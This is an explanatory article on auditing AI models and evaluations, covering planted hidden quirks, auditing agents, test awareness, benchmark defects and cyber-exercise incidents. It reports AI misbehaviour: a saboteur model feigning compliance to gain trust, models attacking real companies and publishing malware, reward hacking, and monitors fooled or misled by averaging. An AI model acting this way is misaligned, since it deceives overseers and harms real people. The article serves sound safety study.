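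Agents found the hidden goal in 13% of single runs and tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many investigations in parallel and combined their findings in an outer loop, the success rate rose to 42%. Four independent runs, each with a 13% chance of success, would include at least one success 43% of the time. Repeated independent attempts could therefore explain the whole gain, if the outer loop can tell the right answer from the wrong ones.

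The evaluation agent received a description of a behaviour and built a test for it. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished a model with the planted behaviour from one without it. Most of the failures were on a few subtle or rare behaviours. Anthropic says in its summary that these tests measure what they are supposed to. The evidence doesn't quite establish this, because planting a behaviour can change a model in other ways, and a test that detected one of those side effects instead could also distinguish the two models.

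The red-teaming agent held hundreds of conversations in parallel, with no particular behaviour to look for, and produced many possibly concerning transcripts for a person to review. Together they found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. The agent also found behaviours that nobody had planted, including the "spiritual bliss" state that Anthropic described in its assessment of Claude 4. Without a complete list of these unplanted behaviours, nobody can calculate what share the agent finds.

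Anthropic acknowledges that it developed the investigator on the same game it used for the test, so the 13% and 42% figures may be unrepresentative. Planted behaviours may also differ from those of real models. The agents sometimes lost track of a long investigation in ways a person wouldn't, so they are imperfect stand-ins for human auditors when researchers compare tools.

### Fifty-six models with hidden quirks

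Sheshadri and colleagues tested an agent on many more targets. They made 56 models by planting each of 14 quirks in Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. They trained each model on either conversations that displayed its quirk or synthetic documents that described it, then trained it not to confess by one of two methods. The more effective method, KTO, uses confessions as examples to avoid and answers that reveal nothing as examples to imitate.

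The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. Three of the tools bypass the target's usual behavior as a chat assistant. In text completion, the target continues raw text, such as a letter that begins "Dear". In user sampling, the target writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the target's answer. Each tool also had a version in which a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time.

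| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that identified the quirk |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion with the helper | 58.0% |
| User sampling with the helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with the helper | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from another auditing tool, Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering, which adds an "honest" direction to the target's activations | 22.3% |

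These averages combine very different results for different targets. Text completion with the helper succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models that had learned their quirk from documents and had the weaker training against confession. This is unsurprising, since the tool prompts a model trained on documents to write more of them. On models trained on conversations and then with KTO, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

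A tool's success can therefore depend on how the researchers planted the flaw. A flaw that emerged during ordinary training would have no documents describing it, and might be more diffuse in the network. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that their models may be easier to audit for this reason. Nobody knows which of the success rates, if any, would carry over to natural flaws.

### Good evidence that the agent misreads

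Some tools produced relevant evidence that didn't help the agent. One target hardcoded test cases, writing programs that returned the expected answers without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a direct clue to the quirk, but agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Another target grew peppier as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with the user.

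Under honesty steering, targets often claimed misalignment they didn't have, and agents spent their time on these false leads. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and in half of these runs they used the questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. The summaries helped agents find a tendency to defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but agents with the summaries found a quirk about animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60.

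Interpretability tools sometimes made a large difference. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder added, and 14 with activation oracles, which are models trained to describe activations in words. Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help to use such tools well.

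### What the success rate leaves out

All 56 models have a planted quirk. The agent is told this and instructed to keep searching even if it is certain it has found the answer. At the end it may submit ten predictions, and the run counts as a success if any of them matches the quirk. A successful report can therefore contain nine wrong findings. The score measures sensitivity to planted flaws but can't measure specificity, because every model has a planted flaw and wrong guesses aren't penalized.

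Sheshadri and colleagues accidentally trained some of their models to have a flaw that wasn't on the answer key. They had a language model scan 11,060 investigation transcripts for unplanned behaviour. In about a fifth of them, the target model continued past the end of its answer and invented the user's reply. The cause was a bug in the KTO training data, where an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

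An agent that reported this fault would have received no credit, because the grader accepts only the planted quirk. The scan also flagged other unplanned behaviours, which would have looked like discoveries too if the researchers hadn't tried, and failed, to reproduce them reliably in about 17,000 further samples.

### Findings on models with no planted flaw

To measure false alarms, researchers have to audit models without a planted flaw. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, did this as a control. They asked an ordinary Llama 3.3 70B model 50 questions, such as what made it different from other AI assistants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read one answer to each question and either described a hidden quirk or concluded that there was none. The researchers repeated this with 100 random selections of answers for each of three system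 prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The auditor correctly found no quirk in 8%, 49% and 53% of the selections for the three prompts.

The lowest figure came from a prompt that forbade the target to deny having a goal. The target typically made one up, such as maximising user engagement, and the auditor reported it. The method relied on confessions reflecting something in the model, but this prompt produced them regardless of whether the model had a hidden goal. The auditor's instructions made false reports more likely by telling it to commit to the most likely behaviour even if the evidence was weak.

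Even the best of these rates would make most reports wrong when hidden goals are rare. If 5 of 100 models had a hidden goal, an auditor that detected all 5 but also reported a goal in 47% of the others would raise about 45 false alarms, so only one report in ten would be right. However, these rates were measured on a single model, with an auditor that couldn't ask follow-up questions. An agent with tools might reject more of the invented goals.

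*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind game with five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and two were benign. An auditing agent generated about 2,100 conversations, and a human researcher had two hours to study the results. The researcher identified all five models correctly, with more than 97% confidence for each saboteur and less than 50% suspicion of each benign model.

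The agent's summary and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had found clear evidence against the other two and almost always flagged it correctly in individual transcripts, but lost it when combining the results. Averaging can hide rare evidence because 20 maximum scores among 2,100 transcripts raise the mean by less than 1% of the scale. The human researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

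The benign models also showed some warning signs. One, acting as a monitor, gave a clearly false report, and both scored significantly higher for misalignment than the production version of Sonnet 4.5. Treutlein and colleagues say that the agent would have caught the saboteurs by itself if the benign models had been as well behaved as the production model. But a rule that flagged every model scoring above the production version would have flagged the two benign ones as well. Two benign models are also too few to estimate a false alarm rate, because an auditor that wrongly accused half of all benign models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

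### Audits that the target recognises as tests

One saboteur in that game received an unauthorised request to release an AI model and refused. Its private reasoning referred to its hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic, raised the possibility that the request was a test, and noted that refusing might earn it more trust. The refusal alone would have counted as good behaviour, and the auditor could tell otherwise only because it had access to the reasoning. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained their saboteurs to evade audits, so the game provides little evidence about models that would evade them.

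The problem is serious for tools that invent their scenarios. Anthropic released one such tool, Petri, in October 2025 to test models in conversations with simulated users and tools. One model acts as auditor, a second is the target, and a third judges the transcript (*Audit tools of the trade*, 2026). *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) states that such audits assume the target behaves in the simulation as it would in real use.

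A target model's beliefs about its situation can bias an audit in either direction. The target may behave better than usual if it suspects an alignment test, or worse if it thinks its surroundings are fake and nothing real is at stake. Evaluators can cause the second problem by wrongly telling a model that a real network is simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (2026) looked for both kinds of awareness in models' written reasoning during Petri audits. Most of the models raised the possibility, in a majority of runs, that services such as GitHub were simulated. That count includes runs in which the model didn't accept the possibility.

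Role-playing can also inflate a result. In *Gram* (2026), Google DeepMind tested Gemini models in 17 simulated scenarios that gave them an incentive to commit sabotage. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs, and many of these cases were due to overeagerness, including excessive role-playing. A model that is playing a role may commit sabotage in a simulation without being likely to do so in real work.

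A target model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so the suspicions it writes down give only a lower bound on how often it recognises one. Ahlqvist and colleagues also used a realism win rate. The target model sees one transcript from an audit and one from real use, and chooses the more realistic. The win rate is how often it chooses the audit transcript, so 50% would mean that it can't tell them apart.

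They tried two remedies. In critique refinement, the auditor drafts several versions of each action, and copies of the target model criticise them and choose the one most like real use. The other remedy, for coding audits, runs the target inside a real agent harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Anthropic describes this as an add-on to Petri called Dish.

| Target | Standard audit | With critique refinement | Coding audit | Coding audit with real harness |
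|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

In coding audits, using both remedies worked better than using either alone. With only one, every target still picked out the real transcript at least 74% of the time.

These figures probably overstate how often a target recognises an audit during one, when nobody has asked it to look and it has no real transcript for comparison. A target could also pick out the audit in each pair by its subject, since audits contain more misconduct than ordinary chats. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) guards against this by including misaligned behaviour in 10 of its 30 real comparison sessions. Its audits continue from other real sessions, and it checks whether each continuation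 looks less realistic than the original session.

Making an audit more realistic can introduce a new fault. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a classifier that sends implausible moves back for rewriting, and made the scenarios more believable. Together, these changes reduced test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. But the rewritten scenarios often placed the opportunity for misconduct later and surrounded it with mundane material, and some targets missed it. A low score for drastic action might then mean only that the target never noticed the opportunity. Some cues that a scenario is a test can't be removed, because testing how a model uses unusual authority requires giving it that authority.

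The evidence is mixed on whether realism changes what an audit finds. With critique refinement, scores for concerning behaviour rose for three targets and fell for GPT-5.5. In standard audits, GPT-5.5 had often taken drastic steps such as emailing a regulator, but the more realistic audits lacked the blunt provocations that triggered them. Sonnet 4.6 became more likely to go along with harm hidden in routine work. Critique refinement also pulled the audits away from their assigned scenarios, so these changes don't show the effect of test recognition alone. In a separate study from its fellows programme, Anthropic gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. The average realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of reward hacking (gaming a task's scoring) did not change significantly. Recognising a test may have little effect on reward hacking, or the audits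 may still have been too easy to recognise.

A Petri score also depends on the auditor and the choice of scenarios. *Audit tools of the trade* found that the context given to the auditor can affect how much misbehaviour it elicits. Anthropic advises using Petri scores mainly to compare models. But a comparison is fair only if the audits are about equally convincing to each model, and in the standard audits the realism win rate ranged from 1% for GPT-5.5 to 14% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

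## Audits and incident reports from evaluation pipelines

A test of an AI agent can mislead even when its scenarios are realistic, because a fault at any stage of the evaluation pipeline can change the published score without stopping the test. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a common scoring method, have the easiest pipelines to check. Many are public, so outsiders can examine them task by task.

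### From task to summary score

SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark of 500 programming tasks, has the usual stages of an evaluation pipeline. The agent receives a bug report and a copy of the program that predates the fix. It works in a software environment, which produces a log, and submits a change to the code. Tests that the agent has never seen then determine whether the change passes, and the score is the share of tasks passed.

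| Stage | Assumption | A failure that leaves the score looking normal |
|---|---|---|
| Task | An agent with the ability in question can solve it as stated, and an agent without it can't | The description omits something that the tests demand |
| Environment | The tools, files and connections are what the designers think they are | A program that the agent needs is missing, or a connection that should be closed is open |
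| Log | The record covers everything that affected the result | The agent acts on systems outside the record |
| Grader | It accepts all correct answers and no others | The tests reject a correct solution because it uses a different name |
| Summary score | The runs it counts are comparable and none is missing | The evaluator leaves out runs that crashed |

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reduces most of this to two conditions. Task validity means that an agent succeeds at a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that the grader passes a run if and only if the agent succeeded. A pass means that the agent has the ability only when both conditions hold. The log and the summary score fall outside this scheme, but they matter when checking whether the two conditions held.

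Zhu and colleagues turned the conditions into a checklist and applied it by hand to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in how they reported results. These counts are a poor measure of how serious the flaws are, since one bad task in a thousand violates a strict "if and only if" condition. Zhu and colleagues therefore also ran experiments to measure how much each flaw changed the scores.

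### Agents that score by doing nothing

The most obvious of these faults was in the airline section of τ-bench, which tests how well an agent handles customers' requests. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent is supposed to recognise this and refuse. But an empty response also passed, so an agent that did nothing scored 38%, compared with 35% for one built on GPT-4o.

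The do-nothing agent is a null baseline, like a network with random weights. Its result doesn't show that the GPT-4o agent was useless. Suppose that 38 of 100 requests are impossible, and an agent passes those by doing nothing. If the GPT-4o agent's 35 passes were all among those 38, it completed none of the 62 possible requests, but if they were all among the 62, it completed 56% of them. A single score can't distinguish these cases, but separate scores for possible and impossible requests would.

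In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any job. The grader for KernelBench, a benchmark of writing fast programs for graphics processors, runs each submission and a correct program on automatically generated inputs and compares the outputs. This catches a mistake only if the inputs expose it. For example, the function relu(x) turns every negative number into zero, so a grader that supplied only negative numbers would accept a program that always returned zero. Incomplete tests of this general kind inflated KernelBench's rate of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

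Faults can also push a score in opposite directions. WebArena, which tests agents on simulated websites, overestimated performance by 5.2% because of how its grader matched text. Earlier research had found that request limits on its sites stopped agents from finishing some tasks. Errors like these can partly cancel, so the average could look reasonable even if many individual verdicts were wrong.

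### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was the result of an audit. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and kept 500 that seemed sound. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company later stopped reporting scores on the set.

The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers examined each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. In another 26, the tests checked for functions that the description never mentioned.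 The other 7 had various faults.

One task is to make a diagram tool take account of type hints in Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description doesn't mention that name. An agent that solves the problem without using that name fails because the tests can't start. In another task, the original programmers had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests cover all three even though the description covers only one.

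The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that o3 often failed. For the whole benchmark, the audit shows that at least 82 of 500 tasks (16.4%) are seriously flawed. It doesn't give an upper limit, because nobody checked the other 362 tasks in this round. It was also a poor way to find tests that accept wrong solutions, since tasks with such tests tend to look solved. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work that looked for such tests and found that agents could pass 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without a correct solution.

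OpenAI's other reason was contamination. The tasks come from public code, which developers use to train models, so a model may have seen the official solution. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. Each could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed them in its questions, so a separate judge model checked the strongest cases for leaks. People then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published. This is good evidence that each model had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how many.

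### A grading fault that looks like a gain in ability

Flawed tests and contamination are worse together. To pass one task, a model must add a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly require. While working on this task, GPT-5.2 recalled from the program's release notes that such a parameter was added around that version. The task was one of 31 that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI considered them almost impossible.

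A hypothetical comparison shows how this can affect a score. Two models are equally good at fixing bugs, and each solves 376 of the 418 tasks that OpenAI did not find to be flawed. The older model passes 4 of the 82 flawed tasks by luck. The newer model passes 31 because it has seen more of the relevant release notes.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Other tasks passed (of 418) | 376 | 376 |
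| Flawed tasks passed (of 82) | 4 | 31 |
| Published score | 76.0% | 81.4% |
| Score without the flawed tasks | 90.0% | 90.0% |

The newer model appears to have improved by 5.4 points, although it fixes bugs no better than the older one. Repeating the evaluation would give the same gap. With better tests, the older model would have passed more of the 82 tasks and the gap would have shrunk.

The score actually rose 6 points over those six months, which is 30 tasks. Recall of this kind could account for much of that rise, but we can't tell from the two totals whether it did, because OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 31 tasks earlier models had solved. A small rise in the score therefore doesn't show a rise in ability. The fault also doesn't show that current models are bad at programming. If anything, tests that reject correct work make them look worse than they are.

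Changes at the last stage of the pipeline can also affect scores. On its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "flawed" and says it runs only the 484 tasks it has validated on its own systems. A model that solves 400 tasks would score 82.6% out of 484 and 80.0% out of the full 500. Epoch AI also made major changes to its agent software in February 2026, so a jump between earlier and later scores may come from the software.

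### An AI auditor for benchmarks

OpenAI needed at least six engineers to audit each task. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, used language models instead and audited 50 bioinformatics tasks for less than $15. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks using Auto Benchmark Audit, an auditing agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.7.

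The agent collects each task's instructions, environment, tests and reference answer. It then assesses whether most of a hypothetical group of five experienced developers, given only the instructions, could produce a solution that passes the tests. A defect is major if no amount of expertise could overcome it, and minor if an expert could work around it with some effort. A task that is merely difficult counts as clean.

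The agent reported major issues in 8,819 of the tasks it examined (25.7%) and only minor issues in another 15.1%. In most of the larger benchmarks, it examined a sample of 100 to 500 tasks. The rate of major issues was lowest in mathematics (13.2%), where a task usually has one checkable answer, and highest in safety and alignment (42.2%), where grading often depends on rubrics or LLM judges.

The auditor is an AI, so these numbers are only as reliable as its flags. Wang and colleagues checked the flags in several ways, giving most weight to faults that other people had already decided to fix. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had proposed corrections, which Wang and colleagues divided into 21 issues. The auditor, which saw records of agents' runs but not the corrections, found 14 of these issues, or 17 counting partial matches. It also flagged both of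 the tasks that OpenAI had described in detail, though two well-known examples are weak evidence of how many others it would find.

The researchers then reviewed some flags by hand:

| Flags reviewed | Number | Confirmed | Confirmed at least in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major issues, found without run logs | 56 | 73% | 91% |
| Minor issues, found without run logs | 30 | 63% | 83% |
| Major issues in SWE-bench Verified, found with run logs | 25 | 92% | 96% |

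If 73% is typical, about 19% of the tasks have a confirmed major issue instead of 25.7%. This rough estimate may be too low, because flagged tasks had 1.6 major issues on average and a task is flawed if any one of them is real. A larger uncertainty is that the 56 flags came from 12 prominent benchmarks that AI developers use in their announcements. Most of the 168 benchmarks came from a research conference, including many with the highest issue rates. The hand review therefore doesn't show how accurate the auditor was where it reported the most faults.

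One case suggests that the auditing agent sometimes applied its method beyond its scope. It reported major issues in 197 of 200 items from BenchmarkCards, which appears to be a format for documenting benchmarks, not a set of problems to solve. Asking whether five developers could pass the tests makes little sense for a documentation card, but the agent still returned a severity rating. Excluding BenchmarkCards would lower the overall rate only from 25.7% to 25.3%, but a near-total defect rate in one benchmark is still a reason to check whether the auditor correctly identified what it was rating.

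The auditor also misses many flawed tasks. Without run logs, it reported major issues in 21 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks and minor ones in 36. OpenAI's engineers had found serious flaws in 82 tasks after examining only 138. Even if all 57 tasks the auditor flagged were among those 82, it missed 25. Some of the difference may come from stricter criteria, but a clean result from this auditor is weak evidence that a task is sound.

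The same kind of audit found major issues in 85 of 731 tasks (11.6%) on SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. The rate for SWE-bench Verified was 4.2%. OpenAI preferred the newer benchmark mainly because it found less contamination there, and these figures don't contradict that. But they suggest that switching benchmarks didn't get rid of flawed tests.

Wang and colleagues also recalculated agents' scores without the flagged tasks. Average performance rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and some models changed places in the rankings. The rise alone doesn't prove that the tasks were defective. If an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks, removing 10 that it failed raises its score to 66.7%, whether those 10 were broken or only hard. An auditor that reads failed runs might easily mistake a hard task for a broken one. Wang and colleagues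 ran a statistical test intended to rule this out, and the hand review of SWE-bench Verified also makes it less likely that such mistakes explain most of the rise on that benchmark.

### Tests that reached the real internet

Benchmark defects mostly distort scores, but a fault in a cybersecurity test environment can also harm people outside the test. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

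All of the incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, where the model must break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the environments. Neither company knew until the review. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that Irregular also described the access as unintentional.

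The open connection makes the ability scores from these runs less reliable. In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target and attacked the real company instead. The results of those attacks don't show how it would have done against the simulated network. Runs in which the model never used the connection are less affected, but someone would have to check the logs to confirm that it didn't.

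The models' conduct in the incidents is harder to judge, and Anthropic changed its mind about it. In July it considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had been told that nothing was real, and their written reasoning often repeated this. In September, Anthropic withdrew its July view in an alignment assessment, which concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence with a bias towards continuing and had pursued the task recklessly.

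In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software to a public code repository, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic edited what the model could see and restarted it from points within the log. If the model had acted because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, evidence against that belief should have reduced the behaviour. When the environment looked more real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The belief therefore mattered to some extent, but it can't fully excuse actions that continued after it had become doubtful.

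Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added signs that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The same environment fault exposed different weaknesses in the two models, and a single label such as "operational failure" had hidden that difference.

In July, Anthropic relied on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs, which assumes that the written reasoning reflects what drives the model's actions. The company now says it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. One of its AI monitors made the same mistake in a later test. Given the log of the Mythos 5 incident, it accepted the model's argument that the environment was simulated and concluded that there was no real harm to report.

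Anthropic also rebuilt parts of the Mythos 5 scenario as a test for other models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the 30% figure to real conditions. The results better support the narrower claim that the newer models behave differently from Mythos 5 in this simulation.

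The fault at Irregular affected more than one developer. OpenAI reported in August that a misconfigured Irregular environment had also given OpenAI's models access to the public internet. If developers use the same supplier, their test results may therefore agree because of a shared fault.

An evaluation can also go wrong when its environment matches its design. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had given its agents internet access so that they could look for tools as a real attacker would. According to AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one exercise. A check of the network settings would have found nothing wrong, because the mistaken assumption was about what the agents would do with the access.

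### Extra access in the Zero Energy test

AISI later built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it was meant to test whether a model could find and use a route of attack by itself. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models did so in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt.

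AISI's technical report also discloses that, because of a misconfigured router in the set-up, the models could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines on the network's outer edge. Zorz (2026) quotes the passage in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

The runs can't show that the models would have got through the outer defences, because the models didn't need to, so that part of the conclusion loses its support. The median costs of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra (15.4 hours) and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (42.6 hours) may also be too low for the whole route that AISI intended.

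Much of the result still holds, because the models had to get from the internal services to administrative control of the research systems, and they did original security research to do it. If the router was also misconfigured during GPT-5.6 Sol's failed runs, the extra access alone was not enough to solve the test, and something else must explain the difference between the models. The error may also have made the network more like real ones, which often contain unintended settings, but success on this network doesn't show that the models could succeed on one without such mistakes. Repeating some of the runs with the router corrected would show how much difference the error made.

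AISI knew about the other limits that Zorz lists. It switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no human or AI defenders responding to the attack, and one Windows protection was off because it didn't work well with the simulation software. These conditions restrict what the result applies to, but a reader who knows them can still interpret the result correctly. The router error, by contrast, made the test different from the one AISI thought it was running.

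The phrase "every completed run" refers to the last stage of the pipeline and excludes runs that stopped early. Excluding them does no harm if they stopped because of unrelated technical failures, but it makes the success rate too high if they stopped because the model had used up its budget without success.

### Finding faults in the logs

Logs are the most direct way to discover that an environment was not what its designers thought. Wang and colleagues ran their auditor on eight benchmarks, both with and without logs of agents' runs. With the logs, it reported major issues in 8.5% more tasks on average. Only about 53% of the major issues it found with the logs were also reported as major without them. Wang and colleagues take this overlap as support for audits without logs, but such audits miss nearly half of the major issues found with logs. Changes in the environment during a run were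 visible only in the logs, while ambiguities in a task's description were easier to find in the task files, so neither kind of audit replaces the other.

Anthropic's searches show how hard this is at scale. For the July review, it used an AI agent to find relevant transcripts, but the agent missed a set of runs in which the model also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluation organisation. One recorded a fourth incident, which happened in January 2026 during a test of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

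Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or greater severity. The four incidents helped test the search as known-answer controls, but the test was limited because a scan that missed 40% of such incidents would still find all four about 13% of the time. They may also have been easier to find than any that remain, since earlier searches or chance had already brought them to light.

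A log search can find only what the logs record. AISI discovered its incident because its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. Anthropic likewise says that network logs, transcripts, or checks of every internet connection before a test could have revealed the open connection sooner. Unlike a transcript, a network record shows where the data went regardless of how the model described its situation.

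### Faults that nobody has found or disclosed

Everyone who counts evaluation faults works from those that someone discovered and chose to publish. The expected count is

reported faults = faults that occurred × chance of discovery × chance of disclosure

The number of faults a laboratory reports in its evaluation pipeline depends on how well it looks for them as well as how many there are. Suppose one laboratory has 40 faults and finds 5% of them, while another has 5 and finds 80%. If both publish everything they find, the first reports 2 faults and the second reports 4, so the laboratory with better tests and more careful reviews looks worse. Similarly, a laboratory that reports no faults may have had none, or it may not have looked for them.

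The chance of discovery also depends on the kind of fault. The two organisations that Anthropic was first able to contact had not noticed that a model had broken into their real systems. A test that wrongly accepts a few answers attracts far less attention than a break-in, especially when the score is about what people expected. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified after progress had slowed, and it looked at the failures. It would have had less reason to audit a benchmark on which scores kept rising, even if faulty tests were causing the rise.

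Discoveries come in clusters. OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to start its review two days later. The number of incidents made public that summer depended on both how hard people searched and how often tests went wrong, so it can't by itself show that faults had become more common.

Incident reports don't yield comparable rates because their totals count different kinds of runs. AISI found harmful activity in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. Anthropic's first review found it in 6 of 141,006, or about 0.004%. AISI's total covers repeated runs of the one exercise in which the incident occurred, all with internet access. Anthropic's total covers cybersecurity runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, whether or not the model did. It excludes the set of runs that the first search missed.

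Systematic audits suffer less from this problem, because the auditors choose their sample before they know which tasks are faulty. Even so, Wang and colleagues could include only benchmarks whose materials were available to them, and they left out those with subjective grading. Developers also use private tests to decide whether a model is safe to release. Outsiders can't examine these tests task by task, so it is unknown how many of their tasks are defective.

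## AI image checkers in real use

A faulty benchmark mainly misleads people who work with AI, but image checkers are AI auditors that the public uses directly, often on pictures in that day's news. People have good reason to want help. Das, in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, reports that US adults identified images from early versions of the Midjourney generator about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, which is close to guessing.

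Companies that sell checkers promise much better results. Hive advertised "human-level accuracy", according to CJR's *Do AI Detection Tools Work?* (2025), though Das's figures suggest that this is now a low standard. Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist who studies deepfakes, told CJR that detectors go out of date when they are used on kinds of data that were missing from their training.

This section covers two kinds of checker. A detector looks for traces that generation leaves in an image, and usually returns a probability. A watermark checker looks for a signal that the generator's maker deliberately added. Finding that signal is strong evidence that the image is AI-generated, but not finding it is only weak evidence that the image came from a camera, because the generator may add no watermark or use one the checker can't read.

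### Fifteen authentic war photographs

In spring 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested five AI image detectors on 15 authentic pictures related to the war between the United States and Iran. The pictures came from news agencies, newspapers and Google Earth. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) reports that 10 of the 75 verdicts were wrong. ScamAI misclassified six pictures as AI-generated, ZeroGPT misclassified three, and AI or Not misclassified one. Hive and Sightengine made no errors.

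Fifteen pictures are too few to rank the tools precisely. The 95% interval for ScamAI's false alarm rate runs from about 16% to 68%, and a tool that made no errors on 15 pictures could still have a true error rate as high as 22%. The test also used the free or cheapest version of each tool and counted any score of 50% or more as "AI-generated", so a score of 51% counted the same as one of 99%.

The sample is large enough, however, to cast doubt on one advertised figure. ScamAI's website advertises a general detection accuracy of 95.3%, while warning that accuracy varies by type of media. If that figure came from a test with equal numbers of real and generated images, and every error was a false alarm, which is the reading most favourable to ScamAI here, the false alarm rate would be 9.4%. At that rate, six or more errors in 15 would happen about once in 600 tries. We would expect the worst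 of five tools to have had some bad luck, but not that much. The advertised accuracy probably doesn't apply to pictures like these.

The companies blamed the quality of the pictures. ScamAI's co-founder, Dennis Ng, said detectors generally need high resolution to recognise a real image. ZeroGPT's chief executive, Rawad Baroud, mentioned resizing, compression, unusual lighting, high contrast and blur, and said news images from conflict zones often have several of these qualities. The chief executive of AI or Not also cited low image quality.

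These explanations are plausible, but the test can't confirm them, because nobody ran the same photograph through the tools at several levels of quality. If the explanations are right, ordinary news pictures don't meet an assumption that the tools' makers know about, and the tools returned a verdict anyway. A checker could instead give less weight to its verdict when the file is low quality.

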